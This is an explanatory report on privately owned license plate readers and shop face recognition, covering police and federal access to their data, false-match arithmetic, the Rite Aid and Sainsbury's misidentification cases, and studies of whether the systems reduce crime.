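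Home Depot's spokesperson also told Koebler that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) "has no access to Flock data". That was probably too broad, since Flock admitted later that month to a pilot program with two federal agencies, including Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE. By 2026 Home Depot was making the narrower claim that it does not give federal law enforcement access to its plate readers.

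Home Depot's written policy is also hard to reconcile with what police have described. In 2025, according to Koebler, the policy listed security and legal compliance among the reasons for sharing data with third parties. In May 2026, the New York Post (2026) reported that the online policy ruled out selling or sharing plate information with third parties. That same month, Berlin's police told CT Insider that they had used the chain's cameras. Home Depot may not count police access as sharing with a third party, but a shopper reading the policy probably would.

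Lowe's says it generally keeps plate data for up to 90 days, or longer for an active investigation, according to the New York Post. If a police department keeps its own data for Flock's default of seven days but has standing access to a Lowe's, it might therefore be able to look back much further in the store's records than in its own.

### Live video

Police software can also show live video from private cameras, which lets officers watch people as well as cars. In March 2026 Berkeley's police proposed Community Video Streams, a program in which owners could volunteer their cameras' feeds. The city's oversight board reviewed the proposal alongside plans for 16 city-owned video cameras and a drone program, all on Flock's platform.

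The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) warned that an officer could use these tools together to identify a car by its plate, pull up private and city video of the surrounding streets, and send a drone to follow the car, all from one screen. The board knew of no assessment of the combined system.

The board also found that the private feeds would have weaker notice rules than the city's own cameras. If a federal agency got data from a city camera, the police would have 72 hours to tell the city manager, the city attorney and the council. For the private feeds, they would have 10 days, and the policy did not name anyone they had to tell. The board wanted the 72-hour rule to apply to both and to cover any agency from outside California. It also asked for at least monthly audits of access logs and a contract term requiring the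 city's written consent before Flock changed any feature that affected access to data.

A homeowner who volunteers a feed may be sharing it with more than the local police. Stanley described a Flock training video showing that a police department can give other agencies access to its video system as well as its plate data. Flock, Axon and Motorola each hope to become the "operating system" of police departments, according to the ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), and a company that succeeded would handle private feeds along with the department's other data.

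Doorbell cameras nearly became another large source of data. In October 2025, Flock and Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, announced a partnership to help Ring customers share video with the police. It would have excluded customers who stored their video at home or used end-to-end encryption. Ring ended the partnership in February 2026 after a backlash against its Super Bowl advertisement. Ring already had a similar deal with Axon when it announced the one with Flock, so customers may still have another way to share video with the police.

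### Databases that police pay to search

A car's license plate can end up in a database that police can search even if the car never passes a camera bought by an HOA or store. Tow trucks collect plate reads for Motorola's Digital Recognition Network as they drive through streets and parking lots. The network's usual customers are lenders and insurers, but police can also buy access to commercially collected reads through Motorola's Vigilant.

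This gives the owner of a parking lot much less control than Flock's system does. A landlord who never bought a plate reader cannot switch off sharing, because the data belongs to someone else. The police decide whether to pay for access, and they can search as far back as the company keeps its records. Flock says that some vendors do not require customers to keep an audit trail of searches, though it does not name Motorola.

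Immigration authorities have used Motorola's private database, according to Stanley. Separately, The Intercept described an ACLU of Northern California investigation that found more than 80 of Vigilant's police customers, in a dozen states, sharing data with ICE in violation of state laws or local sanctuary policies. That data came from police agencies, whereas the Digital Recognition Network's reads come from commercial vehicles.

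Motorola also has private customers with fixed cameras. Koebler reported that several shopping malls let police use their Vigilant plate readers, an arrangement much like the one between Lowe's and Flock's police customers.

### How data travels onward

A store may give one agency permission to search its data, but an officer there can run a search for someone else and pass on the result. The log would then show the local officer's name, and it would show who wanted the information only if the officer entered that.

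This has happened many times with police cameras. Out-of-state agencies ran thousands of searches of Connecticut police data, some with reasons such as "Assist ICE", and the Florida Highway Patrol alone ran hundreds. A San Francisco police audit in May 2026 found that a regional intelligence center had made 299 improper searches of the department's cameras over about a year, on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. *Cops Continue To Prove They Can't Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* (Cushing, 2026) quotes the department's statement that these were 0.005% of all searches, which implies a total of about six million, so the 299 could easily have gone unnoticed.

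Federal agencies have also searched police cameras directly. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras, according to police data described in 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department said it had not known it was sharing with CBP. Flock paused its federal pilots in August 2025, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). In June 2026, Flock told Fortune (2026) that it had no contracts with ICE or any other federal immigration agency. It has other federal business, including an award of up to $433,600 to supply the United States Park Police, according to Wimbish (2026) in The American Prospect.

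Police in Mountain View, California, found that Flock had turned on a "nationwide" setting that opened the city's data to federal agencies, including the Air Force. Private camera owners may have avoided some of this sharing because they cannot join National Lookup and, if Flock's account is right, have no such setting.

Police access to a store's cameras does not prove that a particular search included them. In 2025, the Johnson County sheriff's office could search cameras at 173 Lowe's locations. That year it also ran searches with the note "had an abortion, search for female", one of which covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks, according to EFF. There is no evidence that those searches included Lowe's cameras. The sheriff said deputies feared for the woman's safety, while records that EFF obtained describe a death investigation.

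A Houston school district, the closest parallel to a private owner, shared its Flock data with out-of-state police departments, and immigration agents got access through them, according to an investigation by the education news site The 74 that The Waco Bridge cited. The district is a public body, but like a store, it depends on police departments to restrict what happens to the data after it is shared.

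Private camera data is documented as being shared only with state and local police. Lowe's has shared plate data across state lines, and both Lowe's and Home Depot have shared it with police in Connecticut. Separately, police have run searches for immigration agents. A plate read at a Lowe's could easily reach those agents through such a search, but no published log appears to record a case of this. A California class action alleges that Home Depot's plate data reached federal authorities, according to the Daily Journal's *Home Depot sued over license plate reader use in parking lots* (2026). Home Depot denies giving federal agencies access.

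Home Depot's denial does not address indirect access. The company declined to tell CT Insider whether out-of-state agencies could reach its data through local police networks. In May 2026, Connecticut legislators sent Home Depot and Lowe's eight questions, including whether out-of-state police could see the data and whether the stores required a warrant signed by a judge. The questions were published in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *CT Senate & House Leaders Press Lowe's, Home Depot* (2026). In a June letter released by the Office of Rep. Chu (2026), members of Congress asked whether federal agencies had requested plate information for immigration enforcement and whether the companies had complied. Some of the retailers' shareholders wanted similar answers.

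Flock is also giving police customers a way to limit the offenses for which outside agencies can search their data, so a city can block immigration searches. The filter will help only if officers enter the real reason for a search. An officer who enters "stolen vehicle" and then passes the result to an immigration agent would get past it.

### After a city cancels its contract

The activist group DeFlock, cited by Rankin and Lauer, counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract, or turned their cameras off, in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Those decisions apply to the public cameras, so the plate readers at a city's stores and gated communities stay up unless their owners remove them.

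It is much less clear whether police keep access to those private cameras after canceling their contract. There seems to be no documented case of a department that kept searching them, and no record that every department that canceled lost access.

Neither of the nearest examples shows that police can search private cameras without a contract of their own. Police in Colchester, Connecticut, still had access to at least one other department's plate data after public opposition halted their own program, according to Inside Investigator, but that data came from police cameras. In Waco, Texas, Home Depot and Lowe's have Flock cameras, although the city's police have never bought Flock products. This shows that private cameras can operate without a police contract, but not that Waco's officers can search them.

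Police could keep their access to an HOA's cameras after the city cancels its Flock contract, if Flock still gives accounts to departments that buy nothing. In Lakeway, Texas, an HOA's cameras sent the police alerts even though the city council had not approved a contract. Langley told a police audience in 2020 that working with neighborhoods would bring them "more cameras at no cost to you". To end the access, the council would have to ask its police department which private cameras it can still search, and order the department to stop searching them.

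Even then, a store could download an image and send it to a detective. Officers could also ask a neighboring department that still has access to run the plate.

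## How does face recognition in shops work, and why does it flag the wrong people?

A face recognition alert usually goes to a shop's own staff while the shopper is still in the building. A manager or guard has to decide within moments whether to confront the shopper, and a mistake means accusing an innocent customer of theft in front of other people. By contrast, police are the main users of private plate records, and they often search them days after a crime.

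### From suspicion to alert

A shop first enrolls a person by adding their face to its watchlist. The best-documented American example is Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used face recognition from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, later sued the chain. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid took watchlist photos from security video, face recognition cameras and mobile phones, and that some employees photographed a driver's license or a picture on a video monitor. An entry could include a name, a year of birth and the suspected offense. According to the complaint, Rite Aid needed only to believe that someone had committed or attempted a crime in a store, and it trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

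Software then finds and aligns the face in each photo, and a neural network converts it into a set of numbers called a template. Two photos of the same person should produce similar templates even if the lighting has changed. The system also creates a template for every visitor and compares it with each one on the watchlist.

Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system reports a match if the score reaches the similarity threshold. The score is not a probability, so a manager who sees 0.95 can't conclude that the match is 95% likely to be right. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition algorithms, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a threshold that suits one version of the software may not suit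 the next.

Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A high threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people on the watchlist, and a low one does the reverse. Detectives working on an old crime can do without a threshold because they can look through a list of the most similar faces, but a shop can't do that for everyone who walks in.

When the software finds a match, it alerts the staff. Rite Aid's alerts went to employees' work phones and generally showed both photos with an instruction. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

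Staff are supposed to check each match before they act. Sainsbury's, a large British supermarket chain, requires a trained manager to do this, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between two people's faces, so the innocent customers who are flagged tend to be those who most resemble a suspect. This makes the manager's review difficult, as does having to judge the match from a small photo while the customer shops.

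The last step is deletion. A system can discard the template of a visitor who matches no one on the watchlist right after the comparison, but watchlist entries stay for as long as the business chooses or the law allows. Rite Aid generally kept its watchlist photos indefinitely. An old entry can keep producing false alerts long after the suspect has moved away.

### Why a tiny error rate produces many false alerts

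The longer the watchlist, the more likely an innocent visitor is to trigger an alert. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula. If *f* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of faces on the watchlist, the chance of a false alert for each innocent visitor is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* when *f* is very small.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, 10 of whom are on its watchlist of 1,000 people. If the system detects 90% of those 10, it gives 9 correct alerts. Even with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, checking the other 9,990 visitors against the whole watchlist gives each of them about a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alert. That makes about 10 false alerts a day, so fewer than half of all alerts are correct.

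The table shows how the result changes. All the figures are invented, and each row assumes the system still detects 9 of the 10 listed visitors.

| False match rate per comparison | Faces on watchlist | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 9 | About 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
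| 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

A false-alert rate ten times lower makes the system far more useful. The shop could achieve this with better software, or by raising the match threshold and missing more thieves. If the higher threshold cut detection from 90% to 80%, the shop would get 8 correct alerts and 1 false one. Most customers would probably prefer that trade-off, but a manager whose job is to reduce theft might not.

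How rarely people on the watchlist come in matters as much as the software. If only one came in each day, the system in the first row would give about 11 false alerts for every correct one.

A threshold that works well for checking identity documents can produce too many false alerts in a shop. In its one-to-one tests of demographic differences, NIST sets the threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. The risk is low when a border officer compares one traveler with one passport. With 1,000 comparisons per visitor, the same rate would give the invented shop almost 300 false alerts a day.

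NIST found that the formula does not fit a significant minority of search algorithms. Some adjust their scores so that a longer watchlist does not produce more false alerts. A shop would have to ask its vendor which kind of algorithm it is buying and request test results with a watchlist of realistic size.

Unlike in the example, errors in real systems also aren't spread evenly over all visitors. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may trigger an alert on every visit. Ten false alerts a day could therefore mean that staff keep stopping the same few regular customers.

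### Bad photos and distant suspects

A blurry photo can match a stranger, according to *Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by Patrick Grother of NIST. Algorithms work reliably only within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions such as lighting, sharpness and head angle. Outside that range, their scores can be misleading. Grother shows a face image of just 32 by 24 pixels getting a high similarity score against a different person, and false matches becoming more common as the head turns away from the camera.

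Rite Aid had rules about photo quality but often broke them. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. An executive complained that a single photo had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day someone uploaded it. The photo's entry included an instruction for staff to contact the police.

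Sharing a watchlist between stores makes it longer, which usually means more false alerts. Sharing may also catch more thieves, but only if the people added are likely to visit the store. Someone who steals from one shop may well try another nearby. A store in Los Angeles gains almost nothing from a list of people who stole in New York, yet its customers can still be mistaken for them. In the table's third row, the extra 9,000 faces add 90 false alerts and no correct ones, which could be because they all come from distant stores.

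In May 2020, Rite Aid employees in the Bronx, New York, enrolled a suspect in the chain's face recognition system. By July, the suspect's photo had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every one they recorded was a bad match. From December 2019 to July 2020, the chain's system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the matched suspect.

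Facewatch, the British supplier, also lets subscribing businesses share watchlist entries with others nearby. Sharing only with nearby businesses avoids much of Rite Aid's problem, but if a shop adds someone to the watchlist by mistake, other companies' shops can flag that person too.

### How good is the best software?

NIST runs the leading independent tests of face recognition. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on large sets of photos that it keeps private. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had the best result in a search of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. By August 2026 the lead had passed to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced that it ranked first in that test and most others, and that its errors in a test with visa and border photos had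 fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

In a June 2026 demonstration, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They identified him from other photos, including one taken in shadow and one in full profile, though most or all of them failed on a few pictures. Grother told the audience that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable. His caveats included twins, covered faces and demographic differences.

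Face recognition in general is therefore not inaccurate, but a shop can learn little from these results about how many innocent customers it will stop. NEC's 0.07% most likely refers to misses, which are searches that failed to find someone who was in the database. A shop also needs to know how often the software, at the threshold the shop will use, flags people who are not on the watchlist.

The search photos in NIST's demographic tests also differ from the images a shop captures. They resemble visa pictures and were taken under supervision with a dedicated camera, good lighting and no glasses. A shop's camera usually points down from a wall or ceiling at people who are walking, turning their heads and wearing hats. NIST has a separate video test with people who are not cooperating with the camera, and a shop would learn more from its vendor's results in that test.

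A shop may not run the algorithm that did well in NIST's tests. Developers submit prototypes to NIST, while a shop may use an older version for years. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two from 2014 failed to match them.

### Differences between demographic groups

Some software wrongly flags people from certain groups far more often than people from others. In slides updated in December 2025, NIST compared men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, using region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. One algorithm's rate of false alerts was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. NIST also found a gap of about 19 times between West African and East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times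 that of East European women.

The makeup of the test database explains a small part of the largest gap. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances to match someone from her own group. Adjusting for that still leaves a roughly 60-fold gap. The West African gap is harder to explain this way. The database held only 10,675 West African women, so they had fewer chances than East European women of a false match within their own group, yet they got many more false alerts.

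Better cameras would not remove these differences. NIST says false matches vary between groups even when the photos are good, because an algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. This can happen if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the higher-scoring group. A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone, so more pairs from that group score above it.

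If the invented shop's 0.1% false-alert rate applied to one group of customers, and the rate for another group was 19 times as high, a customer in the second group would have a 1.9% chance of a false alert on each visit. Someone in that group who shopped there every week could expect about one false alert a year.

The watchlist itself can cause some groups to get more false alerts than others. False matches are most common between people of the same sex, similar age and similar origin, so if staff mostly enroll young Black men, innocent young Black men will get more false alerts, even from software that is equally accurate for every group. A shop can reduce the differences by buying a better algorithm, but it also has to look at whom its staff enroll.

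### The case against Rite Aid

According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask about accuracy before it used the technology on customers. Its first vendor expressly refused in the contract to guarantee the product's accuracy. The chain ran a trial in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were false, then expanded the program. It later switched to a second vendor and did not ask that one for test results either. An internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

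Rite Aid's face recognition program reached hundreds of stores, mostly in and around large cities. The company didn't tell customers about it and instructed employees not to reveal it. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, compared with about 40% of the stores with face recognition. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low match scores, which made them more likely to be false.

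Employees were poorly equipped to catch the errors. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that anyone had received it, and the materials covered false matches briefly or not at all. Employees were supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking someone to leave, but most entries had no name. Some employees also went beyond the alert's instructions. When the instructions were only to observe a customer or offer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

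In one case the system matched a Black woman with a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and told the woman to leave before they realized the mistake. In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The girl's mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset.

Nobody can calculate Rite Aid's overall error rate because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, although company policy required one. They still logged thousands of false matches in those months. The Bronx photo generated about 1,000 alerts from mid-May to July 2020, nearly 5% of the total, which implies that the system issued more than 20,000 alerts in that period.

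In a statement carried in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a pilot program in "a limited number of stores", and that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial. But many of them rest on the chain's own alert records, which would have been hard to dispute.

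The proposed order of December 2023 barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC's announcement also set out these requirements:

- Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.
- If it used any automated biometric security system in future, it had to post clear notices and tell people when it enrolled them or acted against them because of an alert.
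- It had to investigate complaints about such a system and answer them in writing.
- It had to delete new biometric information within five years.
- It had to stop using a system if it could not control the risks to customers.

According to the FTC's guidance for other businesses, Rite Aid would also need solid proof that any future system is accurate before switching it on. The order binds only Rite Aid, and other companies' legal duties depend on where they operate.

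### Wrongly accused shoppers in Britain

Facewatch and the shops that use it usually blame staff when a shopper turns out to be innocent. In April 2025, a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was banned for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Security video of that visit showed him paying for a £7 packet of cat treats. B&M apologized and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch blamed human error rather than its technology, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026).

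The software may well have recognized Long correctly. He was accused over a visit he really had made, so most likely someone had put the wrong person on the watchlist. A more accurate algorithm would only have flagged him more reliably.

Staff can also mistake someone else for the person the system flagged. In early 2026, the system at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, London, produced an alert about one person, but staff approached another, Warren Rajah, 42, took away his shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's apologized and offered him a £75 voucher. It said that staff had approached the wrong person and that there was no problem with the technology. To confirm that he was not on the watchlist, Rajah had to send Facewatch a photo of himself and a copy of his passport.

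Sainsbury's made a similar mistake on August 6, 2026, at its East Dulwich store. Matt Arnold, 46, had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve an alcohol purchase when managers told him to leave. Facewatch told Asian Trader, a British retail magazine, that its technology was "not at fault". Sainsbury's apologized, blamed human error and suspended face recognition at that store.

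These explanations could all be true, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in defending the software, and an outsider would need the alert and both photos to check them. The distinction matters little to the shopper. In the Sainsbury's cases, the alert prompted the confrontation even if the software had matched the right face, and the manager's review failed to prevent it.

It also limits what customers can learn from Facewatch's accuracy claim. The company says it is 99.98% accurate, and Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* describes this as accuracy in recognizing offenders. If the figure means that the system wrongly flags 0.02% of innocent visitors, the invented shop would have 2 false alerts a day and 9 correct ones. If it means that 99.98% of alerts are right, only one alert in 5,000 would be false. Under either reading,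 the figure would leave out the mistakes involving Long, whom a shop apparently enrolled by mistake, and Rajah, whom staff confused with someone else.

The known cases also don't show how often mistakes happen. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology, said in *BBC- Man wrongly kicked out of Sainsbury's shop using facial recognition* (2026) that it regularly hears from people whom shops have wrongly flagged. These people are not a representative sample, and others who are wrongly flagged may leave without complaining.

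### The newest systems

Face recognition is spreading quickly in British shops. Sainsbury's used Facewatch in seven London stores in February 2026. By July it was expanding the system to 150 stores nationwide, according to OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. If each store resembled the invented shop and the system wrongly flagged 0.02% of visitors, those 150 stores would have about 300 false alerts a day.

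Facewatch also plans to alert the police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a store, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). Civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation". Four seconds gives a manager very little time to compare two faces. Unless someone reviews the match before officers act on it, a false alert could lead to a police stop instead of an awkward conversation at the checkout.

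American examples are harder to find. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (July 2026) described a building in downtown Spokane, Washington, that scans the face of everyone who walks in. Some American venues have also used face recognition to keep out people whom nobody suspected of theft. A New Zealand supermarket group has run a trial of it.

Smaller shops also use face recognition. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*, an October 2026 article about the technology's mistakes, describes a woman whom staff ordered out of a Budgens, a British convenience-store brand with many independently run shops. They accused her of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she said she had not been there for months. Sainsbury's can assign a trained manager to check each alert, but in a small shop the only person on duty may have to do it while customers queue at the till.

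## Do these systems reduce crime?

Homeowners associations and shops pay for these systems and accept occasional false accusations because they expect less crime. Whether the systems succeed depends partly on which outcome is measured. A camera can prevent a crime, help the police solve one, help an owner recover a stolen car, or push a thief toward a street without cameras, and one of these outcomes can change without the others. In a randomized experiment reported in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), police patrols with plate readers made more arrests and recovered more stolen cars, but car theft did not fall.

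The best American study links police plate readers to a modest drop in car theft, and a New Zealand supermarket trial links face recognition to a modest drop in violence and abuse. Both studies have weaknesses that could explain part of the drop they found. There appears to be no controlled study of plate readers owned by an HOA or a store.

### Why counts of "assisted" arrests mislead

Vendors and police often count the cases in which a camera played some part. Flock Safety (2025) announced that its cameras were "a contributing factor" in a significant number of arrests in Oakland, California. *San Francisco police using new technology to target auto break-ins*, published by the City of San Francisco, describes a typical case in which Flock cameras alerted officers to a suspect's car, a drone filmed a burglary in progress and followed the car, and officers arrested three people.

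The cameras clearly helped in that case, but the police might have caught the burglars without them. Suppose a police department solves 100 burglaries with the help of plate records, but would have solved 80 of them anyway through witnesses, fingerprints or doorbell video. The department can truthfully report 100 assisted cases, but the cameras added only 20 solved cases. A count of assisted arrests doesn't show how many would have happened without the cameras.

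Comparing crime before and after installation can also mislead, because crime changes for other reasons too. Car break-ins in San Francisco have fallen 88% from their 2017 peak, according to GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026). The sharp decline began in September 2023, when the city launched an operation against organized theft crews. The city was still calling its Flock cameras "new" the following summer, so they probably did not cause the initial drop. Thefts from vehicles also fell 37% across California from 2022 to 2025, compared with 78% in San Francisco. GrowSF, an advocacy group, credits the enforcement operation, but its figures do not prove that the operation caused the decline.

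Police figures can also be hard to interpret. Police in Eugene, Oregon, said plate readers helped them recover stolen vehicles 30% faster, in 15.3 hours on average. But they gave the 2024 average as nearly 50 hours, which would make the improvement about 70% (Right Now Oregon's *Eugene police say license plate readers cut stolen car recovery times* (2025)). In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a police spokesman told KORN Radio that the department had not done the statistical work needed to link its new technology to changes in crime.

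### The best study of plate readers

In 2026 the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, released a working paper on 216 police agencies that had installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023. They describe it in City Journal. They used Flock's records to identify the month each agency switched on its first camera, then compared changes in car theft at those agencies with changes over the same period at agencies without the cameras.

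West (2026) counts 3,108 comparison agencies in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, while Mourtgos and Adams give 1,800 in their article. Only 168 of the 216 agencies had data from both before and after installation. The median agency started with 6 cameras and had 23 after a year.

| Outcome over the first year | Estimated change | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling in the four months before installation |
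| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Agencies chose whether and when to buy cameras |
| Arrest rate for vehicle theft | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before installation |
| Median recovery time, for vehicles that police or owners found | 0.28 days shorter | Excludes vehicles that nobody found |
| Recovery of all stolen vehicles | No detectable improvement | Cameras play no part in most recoveries |

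This method works only if car theft would have followed the same path in both groups without the cameras. The early changes suggest it might not have. Mourtgos and Adams offer several explanations for the early rise in arrests. If agencies tested some cameras before the recorded date, or if the date is wrong, the cameras may still have caused the rise. If an agency bought them as part of a wider campaign against car theft, the campaign may have caused some of it.

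West works for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against plate readers, but bases these objections on the working paper's own tables. West accepts that the 5.2% figure could be credible evidence of an effect, because the two groups had similar trends on that measure before installation. That figure is the safer estimate for buyers. The study found no statistically significant effect on other property crime, so the benefit probably does not extend beyond what the 5.2% figure measures.

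Even the larger estimates would add only a modest number of arrests. American police cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023. A 15.9% increase in that rate would bring it to about 9.5%, or 13 more arrests for every 1,000 thefts.

The results for recovered cars also show why involvement is a poor measure. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) cites the company's own survey of nearly 700 police agencies. More than 40% of the agencies using Flock said its technology was "involved" in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Yet Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recoveries. They point out that most recovered cars turn up because owners find them or thieves abandon or crash them. A camera can help only if the stolen car passes it with a readable plate that is already on a hot list and an officer is free to respond.

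Flock did not pay for the study. It says it supplied installation data and answered questions about its products but had no role in the design or results. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports that Flock has promoted the findings heavily. In its post, Flock acknowledges that arrests were rising before installation but does not mention that thefts were already falling.

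### Earlier research

The older studies are less encouraging, but they mostly tested plate readers on patrol cars, which read plates only where officers drive, rather than fixed cameras that record one road all day. Besides the Arizona experiment, the strongest is a randomized trial that Cynthia Lum and colleagues published in 2011. They sent patrol cars with plate readers to places with frequent car theft and found no detectable effect on theft.

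In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) studied whether a fixed network of nearly 100 readers in Charlotte, North Carolina, helped detectives close cases. In a simple comparison, police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. After the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

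The same review covers two other evaluations. In Buffalo, New York, researchers studied roadblocks with plate readers in 2017. Violent crime fell in a before-and-after comparison but rose once they adjusted for the seasons. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, a 2025 evaluation found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes after the city expanded its cameras. The city had started another anti-crime program in the same month, and the evaluation had no comparison city, so it could not show which program had worked.

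### Flock's claim to solve 10% of crime

Flock claims a much larger effect than these researchers found. Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* says that police use the company's technology to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study, and two academics oversaw it. One of those academics later questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

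The study also linked each additional camera per sworn officer to a 9.1% increase in the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve (Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety's LPR technology on crime clearance rates*). For a department with 100 officers, that means 100 more cameras. If the effect were proportional, adding 23 cameras would raise its clearance rate by only about 2%, for example from 30% to 30.6%.

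Even this smaller effect may not come from the cameras, because departments that buy many cameras may also have more detectives or easier cases. Mourtgos and Adams warn in City Journal that differences in crime between cities can affect comparisons like Flock's as much as the cameras do. The 10% figure, like the assisted arrests, may also include cases that police would have solved without Flock.

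### Do the results apply to an HOA?

The police ran the cameras in all of these studies. An HOA's cameras could work better because a subdivision with two entrances can record almost every car that enters, while 23 cameras cover only a small part of a city's roads. They could also work worse, because a board cannot send an officer after a stolen car and has no detectives to follow up a plate number.

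HOAs buy cameras mainly to deal with burglary, package theft and break-ins to parked cars, but the 2026 study found a possible effect on car theft and none on other property crime. A thief who arrives on foot, or in a car whose plate is not on any hot list, triggers no alert. The images may still help solve the case later, but no study has measured how often that happens in an HOA.

Deterrence also depends on potential offenders noticing that they are more likely to be caught, as Carr notes in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*. A visible camera and a warning sign may therefore prevent more crime than a hidden camera, but thieves can also use them to tell which neighborhood to avoid.

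If a thief avoids an HOA's cameras by going to the next subdivision, crime falls in the HOA but rises nearby. A 2013 study by Christopher Koper, Bruce Taylor and Daniel Woods found a possible sign of this. Drug crime fell on routes where police had patrolled with plate readers, but rose by a similar amount on routes where officers had checked plates by hand. This is weak evidence about a camera at a gate because the study compared two kinds of police patrol.

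Preventing crime in one place does not always push it elsewhere. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) examined police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, and found that their lasting deterrent effect generally offset any crime they displaced. But those crackdowns were brief and intermittent, so the finding may not apply to fixed cameras, whose locations local thieves can learn.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

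The most detailed test of face recognition in shops comes from New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, ran the system in 25 New World and PAK'nSAVE stores from February 8 to September 7, 2024. The Privacy Commissioner had recommended the trial and monitored it, according to the office's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. The plan called for a similar number of control stores without face recognition (Scoop).

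Each trial store compared shoppers with its own watchlist of past offenders and their accomplices. The stores did not share their lists, which avoided Rite Aid's problem of falsely matching shoppers to people listed by distant stores. When the system reported a match of at least 90%, it alerted two specially trained employees (SupermarketNews' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends*). They had to check the match before anyone approached the shopper.

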